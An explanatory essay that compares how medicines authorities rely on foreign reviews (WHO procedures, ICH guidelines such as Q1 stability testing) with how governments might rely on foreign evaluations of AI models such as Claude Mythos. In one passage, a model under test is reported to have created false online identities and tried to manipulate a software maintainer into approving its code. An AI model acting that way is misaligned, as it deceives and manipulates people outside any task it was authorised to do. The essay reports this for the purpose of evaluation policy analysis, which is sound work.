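# Common technical standards as a precondition for regulatory reliance, from ICH guidelines to AI evaluation

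## Basic terms of drug reliance and AI evaluation

To sell a medicine in a country, a company normally needs approval from that country's medicines authority, which checks that the product is safe, effective and well made. Regulatory reliance means using another authority's review of the same medicine to do part of that checking. Drug regulators have developed shared technical standards over several decades, which make foreign reviews easier to follow. Governments now face a similar problem with advanced AI models. A few public bodies test them, but most countries cannot, and the testers share far fewer standards than drug regulators do. How much this matters depends on what reliance involves, and drug regulators have practised it for longer.

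### A medicine with a foreign approval

Suppose a small authority receives an application for a drug that the European Medicines Agency has already approved. It could review everything from the beginning. *A review of international initiatives on pharmaceutical regulatory reliance and recognition* (Sachdeva, 2024) reports that this can take two or three years in the worst cases in countries with limited regulatory resources, even for products that a strict regulator has cleared. The authority could instead accept the European approval without any review of its own, or read the European review and do only the work that remains.

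The World Health Organization (WHO) set up a procedure for this situation, described in its *Collaborative procedure in the assessment and accelerated national registration of pharmaceutical products* (2018). The company sends the authority its evidence together with the foreign regulator's reports, and the authority promises to keep them confidential. The authority then has to establish that the two products are the same. WHO requires them to have the same formulation, specifications, and essential product information, and to be made in the same factory, down to the individual block. If the company has since added a second factory that the foreign regulator never approved for this drug, the procedure does not cover that factory, even if its record is good.

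The authority then considers whether the foreign conclusion applies locally. Tablets that keep for years in Stockholm may not last as long in a hot, humid climate, and local patients may have other diseases or take other medicines. After addressing these points, the authority makes its own decision.

WHO's *Good reliance practices in the regulation of medical products* (2021) defines reliance as an authority considering and giving "significant weight" to an assessment by another regulator or trusted institution when making its own decision. The body that supplies the assessment is the reference authority, and the body that uses it is the relying authority. The relying authority may do little more than confirm that the product is the same, may also check local conditions, or may carry out a shortened assessment of the data using the foreign report. Several authorities can also divide one review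 among themselves.

Recognition goes further. WHO defines it as "acceptance of the regulatory decision of another regulator or trusted institution", with no additional assessment. It should rest on evidence that the reference authority's requirements are sufficient to meet the relying authority's own, and it usually needs binding legal provisions. For example, the European Union introduced a mutual recognition procedure for marketing authorisations between its member states in 1995.

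People in the field blur reliance and recognition. Sachdeva, for example, introduces reliance as one authority accepting the decisions of another, which WHO defines as recognition. The difference matters because an authority that relies on a foreign assessment has weighed it for itself. WHO holds that authority responsible and accountable for the outcome, so it cannot blame the foreign regulator if the drug harms patients.

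The assessor in the small authority may have three documents to read. The company writes the dossier, which contains its evidence about the product, from the chemistry to the clinical trials. The reference authority writes the assessment report to explain what it found in the dossier and why it decided as it did. Inspectors write the inspection report after visiting a factory, laboratory or trial site to see whether the work there follows the rules. The assessor needs the assessment report to avoid redoing the reference authority's reasoning, and the dossier to check that reasoning against the data. The inspection report matters because even a well-argued review doesn't make up for poor conditions at the factory. WHO considers that reading an inspection report is mostly enough to spare the authority its own site visit.

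According to WHO, the public versions of assessment and inspection reports normally lack some of the detail needed for a decision. WHO's procedure therefore depends on companies agreeing to share fuller versions, including commercially sensitive data.

Four names recur wherever regulators discuss these documents:

- The International Council for Harmonisation (ICH), which regulators and industry associations from Europe, Japan and the United States founded in 1990, agrees technical guidelines for medicines.
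- The Common Technical Document (CTD) is the ICH format for the dossier, in five modules.
- Good manufacturing practice (GMP) is the set of rules for how companies make medicines, control their quality and keep records, and inspectors check factories against it.
- Good laboratory practice (GLP) is the set of rules for how laboratories plan, run, record and archive non-clinical safety studies, meaning studies in animals or cells rather than in patients.

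WHO counts shared standards like these among the things that make reliance easier. They help make a review legible, meaning that an outside reader can tell what the reviewers tested, how they tested it, and why their conclusion follows.

### A model that only a foreign institute has tested

In April 2026 the American developer Anthropic announced an AI model, Claude Mythos Preview, but withheld it from the public because it feared the model could find and exploit security flaws in networks around the world. According to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), the UK AI Security Institute, which tests advanced AI models, was the only government organisation outside the United States with access to Mythos for safety testing. The institute published its findings six days after the announcement.

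Other governments had to rely on published documents. Ireland's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the published technical material and noted that the model was unavailable for independent testing. New Zealand's National Cyber Security Centre cited Anthropic's own report in *The implications of frontier AI models for cyber defence*. Neither agency cited the British evaluation, though the Irish agency may have written before the evaluation came out.

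A government with no testing team that used the British evaluation would be in much the same position as the small medicines authority, and it would need to understand what the evaluation consists of. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, in *Best Practice* (2026), defines an evaluation as a set of tasks that testers give to a model. The tasks come with prompts, which are the written instructions that the model receives, and often with tools, which are outside functions such as a web browser or a program that runs code. Testers also need a way to score the answers, such as an answer key for multiple-choice questions or a rubric for open-ended ones. The rubric states what an answer must contain to earn each grade, and a second AI model often does the marking.

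The AI Security Institute, in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, describes two kinds of task. In a capture-the-flag challenge, the model has to break into a target system and retrieve a hidden "flag", and is scored only on whether it succeeds. Mythos succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level challenges, which no model could complete before April 2025. The institute also built a simulated attack on a company network, with 32 steps from first reconnaissance to full takeover, which it estimates would take a human 20 hours. It scored this task by counting the steps each model completed. Mythos finished the whole attack in 3 of its 10 attempts and averaged 22 steps, against 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6.

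Those numbers are hard to interpret without knowing the test conditions. The institute directed Mythos to attack and gave it network access. For the simulated network, it allowed up to 100 million tokens (the fragments of text that models read and write) per attempt. Performance was still improving at that limit, so a tester who allowed more tokens might well get a higher score from the same model. Testers call this part of their work elicitation, which means adjusting prompts, tools and settings so that a test shows what a model can really do.

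The simulated network also had no active defenders, and the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms. The institute therefore would not say whether Mythos could break into a well-defended system. It was unsure of the result's external validity, meaning whether the result holds outside the test.

The institute ran these tests itself, whereas a drug assessor mostly reads about tests that the company ran. The closest AI equivalent of a drug dossier is the developer's own model report, also called a system card, though it can include results from outside testers. Anthropic's card for two later models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, includes results from the British institute's testing alongside the company's own. The Norwegian research laboratory Simula, in *CAISS analysis of Anthropic's system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, noted that some of the headline results depend on in-house methods, large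 computing budgets or configurations that Anthropic does not offer to the public.

### Kinds of AI evaluation

The British tests of Mythos were capability evaluations, which measure how well a model can do a task. Governments usually have other questions too, and the Network distinguishes the methods for answering them. A propensity evaluation measures how likely a model is to behave in a certain way, such as deceiving its user when its instructions don't call for it. In a safeguard test, often called red-teaming, testers act as attackers and try to get past the refusals and filters the developer has added.

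A human uplift study is an experiment in which one group of people attempts a task with the model's help and another attempts it with, for example, an ordinary internet search. The uplift is the difference between the two groups' results. This method resembles a clinical trial more closely than the others do.

The answers can differ. A very capable model behind strong safeguards may give a novice hardly any uplift, and a model that could do serious damage may show no inclination to do so. A test can also produce evidence it was not designed to collect. eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents* describes a 2026 test in which the British institute switched on internet access and switched off the developer's cyber filters to measure a model's maximum capability. The model researched the maintainers of a software project, created false online identities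 and tried unsuccessfully to persuade one maintainer to approve its code. The capability test thus produced evidence about behaviour. Because the filters were off, the episode reveals little about what an ordinary customer could get the model to do, though a foreign official who read only the headline could easily think otherwise.

### The AI institutes and the Network

Several other countries now have bodies like the British institute. The United States has the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), France has the National Institute for AI Evaluation and Security, and Australia, Canada and Singapore each have an AI safety institute.

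These bodies meet in the Network, which began in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (AI Security Institute, 2026) lists ten members: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. The members adopted the present name in December 2025, after a meeting in San Diego. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* presented the change as a new focus on the science of measurement, and Britain took over as coordinator. Germany, Brazil, Israel and China have also set up institutes, according to CEPA's *Britain sets AI safety standards*, but none is listed as a separate member of the Network.

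The Network published its first guidance in July 2026. It covers automated evaluations, mostly of capability, and leaves propensity, safeguard and uplift testing for later.

### Findings without licences

A medicines authority reviews a drug and decides whether to approve it, and the company cannot lawfully market the drug without approval. Most AI institutes do not issue licences, but test models with developers' permission and publish their findings.

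Events in 2026 have strained that arrangement without replacing it. On 12 June the US Department of Commerce, to which CAISI belongs, barred non-US nationals from using Mythos 5 and Fable 5, and Anthropic suspended both models for everyone a day later. The department lifted the order less than three weeks after issuing it, as Chatham House recounts in *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026). A government can therefore block a model, but this one did so through export controls, a tool of trade and security policy, and no institute granted or withheld a licence.

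The European Union has the most developed rules. In *Mythos, Project Glasswing and regulating catastrophic risk caused by AI models*, the law firm CMS explains that signatories to the EU's code of practice must complete a full assessment of systemic risks and their measures against them two weeks before a model goes on the market. The companies carry out this assessment themselves and, unlike drug makers, do not have to wait for regulatory approval.

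In August 2026, Britain was considering a legal requirement for pre-release testing, eWeek reported. Testing was still voluntary the next month, when Anthropic reportedly declined to submit a newer model, Mythos 5.1, to the British institute but gave similar American organisations access, according to ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*. A critic quoted in The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports* complained that an institute in this position "has no teeth" and called for mandatory testing.

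To sell a drug in a country, a company must submit its dossier there, whereas an AI developer can choose who tests its model. A government that has no licence to withhold has little influence over that choice. Singapore has its own institute, but the minister Tan Kiat How said that his government had no direct access to Mythos, as The Online Citizen reported in *CSA orders critical infrastructure owners to review cybersecurity as AI threats escalate* (2026). Germany's cybersecurity agency held talks with Anthropic but could not test the model either, according to The Decoder's *Claude Mythos is a wake up call for Europe's AI safety apparatus*. For governments like these, a foreign evaluation may be the only independent evidence available.

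Where an institute makes no decision, another government has nothing to recognise in WHO's sense of the word, but it can still rely on the institute's assessment. WHO's definition of reliance covers assessments by any trusted institution, and medicines authorities already use those from WHO's own prequalification programme, although WHO is not a regulator. That programme reaches a verdict on each product, whereas the British evaluation of Mythos produced scores, caveats and advice about security updates, access controls and logging. A foreign government that gives the evaluation significant weight must still decide for itself what to do about the model.

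## Does reliance require common standards?

A small authority that uses a European review still answers for the result, so it needs grounds for believing the review. Common standards are an obvious place to look for them. The argument that reliance cannot do without them runs like this:

1. To rely responsibly, an authority must know what the foreign review shows about its own question.
2. To know that, it must know how the company produced and arranged the evidence, and how the reviewers judged it.
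3. Only common standards give it that knowledge at a cost a small authority can bear.
4. So common standards are a precondition for reliance.

The conclusion follows if the premises are true, but two of the three claim too much.

### Testing the premises

It is hard to dispute the premise that an authority must know what a review shows about its own question. An authority that gives weight to a review without asking whether it applies to local patients is merely copying its conclusion. But common standards don't guarantee that the review applies. Sachdeva, a WHO inspector, wrote in 2024 that ICH's guideline on stability testing sets the test conditions for temperate and subtropical climates, but that regulators never reached global agreement on long-term test conditions for hot ones. A tropical country could follow every ICH guideline and still not learn from a European review how long tablets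 will last in its own pharmacies.

The premise also doesn't specify how much an authority has to know. One authority may only want to know whether a competent regulator has authorized the product for its own market, which a short certificate can show. Another may want to know whether the benefits outweigh the risks in its own patients, most of whom also take HIV treatment, and for that it has to see who took part in the trials.

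An authority may not need to know how the company produced the evidence or how the reviewers judged it. A nurse can use a thermometer without knowing how it works, because thermometers of that kind have been accurate before. Similarly, if very few of the medicines a regulator approved over twenty years turned out to be unsafe or useless, its next approval is good evidence, even for an authority that has never seen its methods. But the record is good evidence only for similar products. When a regulator approves its first gene therapy, its record with tablets is a poor guide, so a relying authority has to ask about the methods.

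An assessor can also understand a standard that their own country doesn't share. If a Japanese report stated which tests the reviewers required and what result they counted as a pass, a Peruvian assessor could follow it even if Peru had not adopted the Japanese rules. The need to understand a review therefore supports requiring standards that the reader knows, but the argument for requiring common standards also depends on the premise about cost.

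How much common standards reduce regulators' work depends on how many authorities want to read one another's assessments. If 20 authorities all want to do so and each has its own standards, each must learn 19 foreign systems, for a total of 380. With one common standard, each learns only that one, and the total falls to 20. But a small authority doesn't usually need to read every other authority's assessments. According to WHO, Singapore's Health Sciences Authority has a faster route for changes to medicines already on the market, which companies can use if one of five reference agencies has approved the identical change. Learning five regulators' systems is a lot of work for a small staff, but it is possible.

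Authorities can also learn a foreign method by working alongside the people who use it. Zambia, Zimbabwe, Botswana and Namibia held their first joint assessment session under the ZaZiBoNa initiative in Windhoek in October 2013, starting with applications pending in all four countries. Sachdeva lists mutual trust among the initiative's objectives. A regional project to harmonise guidelines began two years later and eventually absorbed ZaZiBoNa.

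WHO warns that reliance takes an initial investment in legal changes, training, staff exchanges and parallel or joint reviews. Adopting common standards also costs money, because staff have to learn long technical guidelines before they can use them. The word "only" in the premise about cost is therefore too strong for an authority that relies on a few regular sources, and more plausible for a large network whose members all read one another's work.

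### WHO's position on harmonisation

WHO's 2021 guidance on reliance offers support for both sides of the argument. WHO calls convergence and harmonisation "important enablers" of reliance and says that the more similar authorities' requirements are, the more opportunity they have to rely on one another. Its example is the CTD, the common format for dossiers. But WHO also states that differences in standards and practices "do not prevent one authority from relying on another", particularly where the relying authority has limited capacity and expertise.

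WHO words some conditions for reliance strictly. The relying authority needs staff who are competent to use foreign information, and it can practise reliance "only if" it has assurance that the medicine is essentially the same one. WHO doesn't include common standards among these conditions. It mentions differing evidentiary standards as a potential barrier, in the same paragraph as translation costs and the level of detail in reports. It gives lack of access to a reference authority's complete assessments a separate heading and says this can be a major barrier.

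WHO is most tolerant of differing standards where the relying authority is weakest. It gives no reason, but probably a weak authority has no good alternative. A well-staffed authority can do its own review if it finds a foreign one hard to follow, but a weak authority that rejected the foreign review would have to approve the medicine on less evidence or leave patients without it. But a weak authority is also the least likely to notice when a difference in standards matters.

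As a safeguard, WHO wants authorities to rely on systems that are equivalent or superior to their own. This works when standards differ only in strictness. If one regulator demands two convincing trials and another accepts one, the first regulator's approval will satisfy the second. But many differences concern the kind of evidence required. One regulator may accept a comparison with a placebo while another wants a comparison with an existing treatment, and a trial that provides one comparison may not provide the other. An authority also can't tell whether a foreign system is equivalent or superior without knowing something about its standards or asking someone who does.

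WHO also advises authorities to rely on regulators that apply international standards. The August 2020 draft, *Good reliance practices in regulatory decision-making for medical products* (2020), says authorities "should preferably rely" on such regulators. The final text drops "preferably", which makes the wording slightly stronger, but it is still advice about good practice. Both versions include the sentence about differences.

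An earlier text, WHO's *Guidance on good practices for desk assessment of compliance* (2018), looks less permissive. In a desk assessment, an authority checks a foreign factory, laboratory or trial site from documents instead of visiting it. WHO writes that mutual recognition "works well if there are common technical standards", along with good regulatory practices, clear legislation, trust and political will. But this sentence is about recognition, where an authority gives up its own assessment and so has good reason to ask for more assurance than it would for reliance.

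Even for recognition, common standards are only one of several ways to show that two regulatory systems are equivalent. Under WHO's 2021 guidance, mutual reliance or recognition usually requires proof of equivalence. Authorities can base that proof on experience with each other's assessments, joint activities and staff exchanges, as well as on adherence to the same international standards.

Under the 2018 guidance, a closer relationship between authorities also reduces the paperwork. Where a mutual recognition agreement exists, a copy of the manufacturing licence may be enough. Under a looser arrangement, WHO wants the authority to see documents including a full inspection report, proof that the factory corrected any faults, and complete batch records.

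### What "precondition" could mean

Much of the disagreement comes from the word "precondition", which can refer to claims of very different strength. The strongest is that no authority can rely on another at all unless the two share standards. A weaker claim is that an authority could accept another's decision alone without common standards, but needs them to understand why the reviewer approved the drug and whether those reasons hold locally. The weakest is that common standards reduce the resources that reliance requires.

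The claim that common standards reduce the work of reliance is the easiest to accept, and WHO's lists of documents support it. Strictly speaking, reducing the work doesn't make common standards a precondition. But an authority with two assessors may be unable to read foreign reviews at all without that reduction, in which case the distinction has little practical importance.

Regulators relied on one another before ICH existed, so the claim that all reliance needs common standards can be tested against that history.

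### The certificate of 1969

WHO set up its certification scheme in 1969, 21 years before ICH was founded. It now describes the scheme as one of the earliest instruments for promoting reliance. A company exporting a medicine asks its home regulator for a certificate of a pharmaceutical product and files it with its application abroad. In the version WHO adopted in its 2021 report, the home regulator attests that it has authorised the product, or explains why it hasn't. The regulator also states whether the product is on sale there, confirms that the labelling is what it authorised, and attests that inspectors visit the factory at suitable intervals to check it against WHO's GMP rules.

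The certificate contains no information about the trials or why the reviewers found them convincing. The home regulator has to give a reason only when a product lacks authorisation, and it has no obligation to supply anything further. If a serious quality defect turns up, the importing authority may obtain the inspection reports in confidence, but by then patients may have taken the product.

Authorities still rely on these certificates. WHO names Benin, Bolivia, Cameroon, Cuba, Haiti and Honduras among the countries that use them instead of a full or partial review. Reliance is therefore possible without common standards for testing medicines and presenting the evidence.

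The scheme still has some common standards, though, because even a bare verdict needs some agreement about what it covers. The World Health Assembly endorsed a set of GMP requirements in the same resolution that launched the scheme, and WHO describes them as the scheme's basis. WHO also urges every authority to use its model certificate without deleting any part of it, which makes the certificates easier to interpret.

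It is less clear how well the certificates worked. According to DIA Global Forum's *Special Section*, the certificates were originally meant to reduce or replace parts of the importing authority's assessment, but acceptance has varied significantly among countries. A WHO expert committee discussed several perceived problems with the scheme in 2007, and WHO did not revise it until more than a decade later.

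Demand for the certificate has also fallen. In 2008, seven of the 21 members of the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation forum did not require it to register a drug. By 2020 the number had risen to 11 because the certificate no longer replaced a full or partial review, according to *Measuring Progress of Regulatory Convergence and Cooperation Among Asia–Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC)*. Some of the 11 may have dropped the requirement only for certain kinds of application.

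This decline doesn't show that accepting a bare verdict had failed. The seven included Australia, Canada, Japan and the United States, which can review medicines for themselves. WHO's Samvel Azatyan, interviewed in DIA Global Forum's *Special Section Part 2*, gave another reason for doing without the certificate. An importing country may already treat the foreign regulator as a reference authority and can use its decisions and information directly.

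### Harmonised law in Europe

The early European procedures test whether common rules lead to reliance, because there the rules came first. After the sedative thalidomide caused deformities in thousands of children, the European Community began harmonising its members' laws on approving medicines in 1965. It hoped that members would then recognise one another's approvals automatically.

*Regulatory Europeanization, National Autonomy and Regulatory Effectiveness* (Feick, 2002) describes two European procedures for reviewing medicines that failed to produce mutual recognition between national authorities. Under the first, introduced in 1975 and revised in 1983, national authorities reviewed the same product one after another or in parallel, with some communication between them. The second, introduced in 1987, added a joint European assessment for certain kinds of medicine, but national authorities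 were free to ignore it. Feick attributes the lack of mutual recognition largely to the authorities' distrust of how their neighbours applied the law.

These countries therefore had extensive common rules but relied little on one another. The rules were legislation, less detailed than the technical guidelines ICH later wrote, so closer agreement on methods might have helped. But more detailed rules would not have removed each country's worry that a neighbour was applying them carelessly.

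The next reform, set out in a directive printed in the Official Journal of the European Communities (1993), required member states to prepare an assessment report on each medicine they authorised and exchange these reports on request, so authorities could now read their neighbours' reasoning. If they still disagreed, a European committee would examine the dispute, leading to a single decision that bound the states concerned.

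Recognition was still difficult. Feick found that disputes rarely reached the European stage, and that only a separate centralised procedure, with one decision for the whole Community, contributed significantly to a single market. Over the years, however, regulators had learned through the failed procedures to understand and talk to one another, and Feick doubts that the later procedures could have worked at all without that.

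### Accepting a verdict without the method

The best test of the claim about using a reviewer's reasoning is a case where that reasoning is missing. In a hypothetical example, an authority has three pharmacists and no statistician. A company applies to sell a new heart failure tablet that a trusted foreign regulator has already approved. The company supplies a valid certificate, but the full assessment report is confidential, and nobody at the authority can read the language of the public summary.

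If the regulator has a good record, the authority can still learn a lot from its approval without knowing the method. Suppose, with invented figures, that 80 of every 100 applications like this one deserve approval by the regulator's own criteria. The regulator approves 76 of those 80 (95%) and wrongly approves 2 of the other 20 (10%), so 76 of its 78 approvals are sound. Its approval therefore raises the chance that the tablet deserves approval from 80% to about 97%. The authority does need some idea of the regulator's error rates, which it might get from later withdrawals and safety warnings.

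But the 97% describes the regulator's approvals as a group, and nothing in the certificate shows whether this tablet is one of the two mistakes. The figure also depends on the regulator's criteria and patients. The authority doesn't know how large the benefit was, whether it showed up in more than one trial, or whether any participants had the kidney disease that is common among its own patients. It also can't tell whether the tablets will keep through a hot season unless the company sends separate data.

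A verdict without its reasons is also hard to update. Suppose that a year later doctors abroad report liver damage in some patients. An authority with the full report could check whether the reviewers had already seen signs of this and judged the benefit worth the risk. With only the certificate, it has to wait for the regulator to decide again. If another trusted regulator refuses the tablet, the authority can pick whichever regulator it trusts more, but it can't tell whether the refusal was based on, say, a comparison with a drug that its own hospitals cannot afford.

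The authority could reasonably approve the tablet anyway, for the same use and the same kinds of patients as in the foreign approval, while asking for stability data and watching for side effects. It should be slow to extend the approval to anyone else. This meets WHO's definition of reliance, but how much weight the authority gives the foreign assessment depends entirely on the foreign regulator's record.

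To go further and use the reviewer's reasoning, the authority must be able to understand the review. Common standards usually make this possible, because reviewers can name a guideline instead of describing each test in full. A much longer report that described everything would also work if its writer and reader shared enough vocabulary. The authority therefore needs to know the reviewer's standards but does not strictly need to share them, though sharing them is often the easiest way to know them.

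Most AI institutes publish findings without a verdict, so a government that wants to use a foreign evaluation has to follow its reasoning. This kind of reliance depends on shared standards more than other kinds do.

### Trust in the reviewer

Sachdeva writes that "trust is the only prerequisite for reliance". On this view, an authority that trusts the reviewer needn't share the reviewer's standards or even know them, much as a patient needn't know which textbooks the surgeon studied. The heart failure example gives this view some support, since the authority made considerable progress using the regulator's record alone. The European experience also supports it, since common law achieved little there without trust.

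But an authority needs some reason to trust one regulator and not another, and that reason often involves standards. WHO calls trust critical to reliance and describes it as confidence that an outcome is based on strong regulatory processes and standards. Its suggested criteria for choosing a reference authority include the application of international standards, long-standing recognition by other countries, and proximity.

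WHO's label for a trustworthy regulator tied reliance closely to common standards. WHO defined a "stringent regulatory authority" by its links to ICH as they stood before 23 October 2015. The label covered ICH's members from the European Union, the United States and Japan, its observers from Switzerland and Canada, and regulators linked to a member by a binding recognition agreement, such as those of Australia and Norway. An authority that trusted these regulators because they had the label was depending indirectly on common standards, even if its own staff had never read an ICH guideline.

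WHO has since developed another label, "WHO-listed authority", which a regulator earns through an assessment of its maturity and performance. In 2026, WHO's *Health products policy and standards* page listed a draft registration procedure for medicines that these authorities have approved. The label is a better basis for trust than membership of a standards body, because WHO examines how the regulator works. WHO still needs a common standard for this assessment, and it uses the Global Benchmarking Tool, which sets standards for regulators, while ICH's guidelines set them for medicines.

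A small authority can trust a reviewer without checking its methods itself, but somebody else must have checked them. That may be WHO's assessors, or other regulators who use the same standards and would notice a departure from them. The main alternative is to judge a reviewer by its past results or by experience of working with it. Both take years, which favours older regulators and familiar kinds of product. AI institutes have existed for only a few years, and every few months developers replace the models these institutes test, so a foreign government has much less experience by which to judge them.

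## ICH guidelines as agreed ways of testing a medicine

If a European assessment report mentions that a company tested a tablet's stability according to ICH's guideline Q1, an assessor in Zambia who has read Q1 can infer that the company probably tested three batches, at one of a few standard temperatures, and had about a year of results when it applied. The assessor doesn't know which properties of the tablet the company measured or how it analysed the results, because Q1 leaves those choices open. A reference to a guideline is therefore useful only to readers who know what the guideline specifies.

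### What a guideline settles

ICH sorts its guidelines into four groups. The table gives an example from each.

| Group | Subject | Example | What ICH settles | What stays open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quality (Q) | The product and its manufacture | Q1, stability | Batches, storage conditions, months of data | Which properties to measure, which statistical method to use |
| Safety (S) | Studies in animals or cells | S7A, effects on vital functions | The company must study the heart, breathing and nervous system | Species, doses and study design |
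| Efficacy (E) | Studies in people, and side effects | E2D(R1), side effects after approval | Definitions and ways of handling case reports | Some local reporting rules |
| Multidisciplinary (M) | Matters that cross the other groups | M11, trial protocols | The layout of the protocol | The design of the trial |

The group names can mislead. "Safety" means laboratory and animal studies, while side effects in patients come under "efficacy".

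Companies can also depart from the parts that ICH has settled. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), for example, issues ICH's guidelines as non-binding guidance, and a company may take another approach that satisfies the law. Q1 itself allows alternatives, such as a reduced testing schedule or a mathematical model of how the product degrades, if the company can justify them. An assessor who reads "according to Q1" therefore has to check whether the company followed the standard approach or justified a different one.

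### Stability testing under Q1

Stability was the first topic ICH took up, and the original guideline dates from 1993. The ICH Assembly adopted a complete revision in Prague on 17 and 18 November 2026, according to GMP Publishing. ICH published the text on 26 November, with several changes from an April 2025 draft (RAPS, *ICH adopts Q1 guideline on stability testing*, 2026), and regulators can now implement it. The details below come from that draft, which FDA released for comment as *Q1 Stability Testing of Drug Substances and Drug Products* (FDA, 2025). Its main figures for an ordinary tablet match those in the guidelines ICH adopted in 2003, so they are probably unchanged in the final text.

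A company with a new synthetic drug puts at least three batches of each strength into storage, in the packaging it plans to sell. At least two must be of pilot scale or larger, so that they resemble what the factory will later produce. Using three batches gives some idea of how much the product varies from batch to batch.

The company keeps samples under two sets of conditions. The long-term condition imitates storage in the intended market. The accelerated condition, 40°C and 75% relative humidity, is meant to speed up any deterioration. (Relative humidity is the water vapour in the air as a percentage of the most that air at that temperature can hold.) The long-term condition depends on the climate zone:

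| Climate zone | Reference long-term condition |
|---|---|
| I and II, temperate and subtropical | 25°C, 60% humidity |
| III, hot and dry | 30°C, 35% humidity |
| IVa, hot and humid | 30°C, 65% humidity |
| IVb, hot and very humid | 30°C, 75% humidity |

Technicians normally test the long-term samples every three months in the first year, every six months in the second, and once a year after that. To apply for approval, the company needs at least 12 months of long-term data and 6 months of accelerated data. A generic version of an existing synthetic drug needs only 6 months of each.

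### From measurements to a shelf life

Shelf life is the time a product stays within its specification under the storage conditions on the label. The company calculates it separately for each property that may change and uses the shortest result.

Take a tablet that must keep at least 95% of its labelled amount of drug. The company plots the measurements for each batch and fits a straight line. It then calculates a lower 95% confidence limit for the batch average, which allows for the chance that the true line is lower than the fitted one. Under Q1's usual method, the shelf life for the batch ends where this limit reaches 95%. The limit at month *t* is

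$$L(t) = a - bt - k\,s\,\sqrt{\frac{1}{n} + \frac{(t-\bar{t})^2}{\sum (t_i-\bar{t})^2}}$$

where *a* is the starting amount, *b* the monthly loss, *s* the scatter of the measurements around the lines, *n* the number of measurements for the batch, and *k* a multiplier from statistical tables. The square root grows as *t* moves away from the middle of the measured period, so the margin widens the further ahead the company tries to predict.

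In an invented example, the worst batch starts at 100% and loses 0.1 percentage points a month, with a scatter of 0.3 points. The company has measured three batches at 0, 3, 6, 9 and 12 months, which makes *k* about 1.83. The fitted line reaches 95% at month 50, but the confidence limit reaches it shortly before month 34.

The company still can't claim 33 months. Nothing measured in the first year can confirm that the drug will go on degrading at the same rate in the third, so Q1 also limits how far a company may extrapolate. The limit depends partly on whether the samples show "significant change" in the accelerated test, for example a 5% change in drug content or too many degradation products. If they do, and the long-term test was at 25°C, the company also tests at an intermediate condition of 30°C. With 12 months of long-term data for a synthetic drug kept at room temperature, the longest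 shelf lives are:

| Result | Statistical analysis supports the claim | No statistical analysis |
|---|---|---|
| Little or no change or variability in either test | 24 months | 24 months |
| Some change or variability, but no significant change in the accelerated test | 24 months | 18 months |
| Significant change in the accelerated test but not at the intermediate condition | 18 months | 15 months |
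| Significant change at both | 12 months | 12 months |

The tablet in the example can have a 24-month shelf life if it shows no significant change in the accelerated test. The company must then keep testing after approval to confirm the part of the shelf life that it extrapolated.

Stricter rules apply to biological medicines, such as antibodies and vaccines, because their deterioration is harder to predict. A company generally needs long-term data from three batches covering the whole proposed shelf life, and it can't use accelerated data to extend it.

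### A temperate shelf life in a hot, humid country

Suppose Cameroon's medicines authority receives an application for this tablet along with the European review. WHO lists Cameroon's long-term testing condition as 30°C and 75% humidity in *Stability testing of active pharmaceutical ingredients and finished pharmaceutical products* (2021). The European shelf life of 24 months was based on samples kept at 25°C and 60% humidity.

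If the tablets lose their drug twice as fast in the hotter, damper air, the same calculation gives a shelf life of only about 20 months. At month 24 the average tablet would contain 95.2% of the labelled amount, which is barely within the specification. A patient who took one probably wouldn't notice a difference. With a less stable product, the tablets could fall well below the specification long before the expiry date.

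The authority doesn't have to repeat the European review to deal with this. Under Q1's standard approach, the only results it lacks are 12 months of measurements at 30°C and 75% humidity, from three batches in the packaging intended for Cameroon. The accelerated results can't replace these, because they help to justify extrapolating from long-term data but don't show how quickly the tablet deteriorates at 30°C. The company may already have some of the missing data if it ran an intermediate test at 75% humidity, so the authority should ask.

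Packaging can simplify the task. A sealed aluminium blister keeps moisture out, so Q1 allows companies to test tablets in these packs at any humidity. The authority then has to consider only the extra five degrees. But if the company sells the tablets in blisters in Europe and in plastic bottles in Cameroon, the European results may be a poor guide even to the effect of temperature.

A company can avoid the problem by testing at 30°C and 75% humidity from the start, because Q1 allows data from a harsher climate zone to be used for a milder one. WHO's prequalification programme, which assesses medicines for use in many countries, wants companies to do this. It bases shelf life on complete long-term data collected under those conditions, to protect quality over the whole period (WHO, 2016).

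For some products, though, dry air is the harsher condition. Eye drops in a plastic bottle slowly lose water through its walls, and they lose it faster in dry air. By the formula Q1 uses for illustration, a bottle loses three times as much water at 25% humidity as at 75%. An authority in a desert country therefore needs low-humidity data for such products, even if they did well in tropical conditions.

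ICH took a long time to include hot climates. An earlier guideline, Q1F, set 30°C and 65% humidity for them after WHO surveyed its member states and met no significant objections. Southeast Asian countries then required 75%. According to European Pharmaceutical Review's *Towards global stability protocols*, this left WHO in a very difficult position, because it had agreed to change its own recommendation to match ICH's. In October 2005 WHO's secretariat agreed to split the hot, humid zone into the present IVa and IVb. ICH withdrew Q1F in June 2006 (Ermer, 2025, *The Draft ICH Q1 Guideline*). The lack of global agreement that Sachdeva described in 2024 dates from this episode. The revised Q1 covers all four zones, but the draft still allows regions to demand harsher conditions than it lists.

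### Carrying clinical results to a new population

Countries differ not only in the heat and humidity that affect a tablet but also in the people who take it. ICH addressed these differences between people in 1998 in its guideline E5, *Ethnic Factors in the Acceptability of Foreign Clinical Data*. In E5, "ethnic factors" include those intrinsic to the patient, such as genes, body weight and kidney function, and extrinsic ones, such as diet, smoking, climate, local medical practice and the other medicines that patients take.

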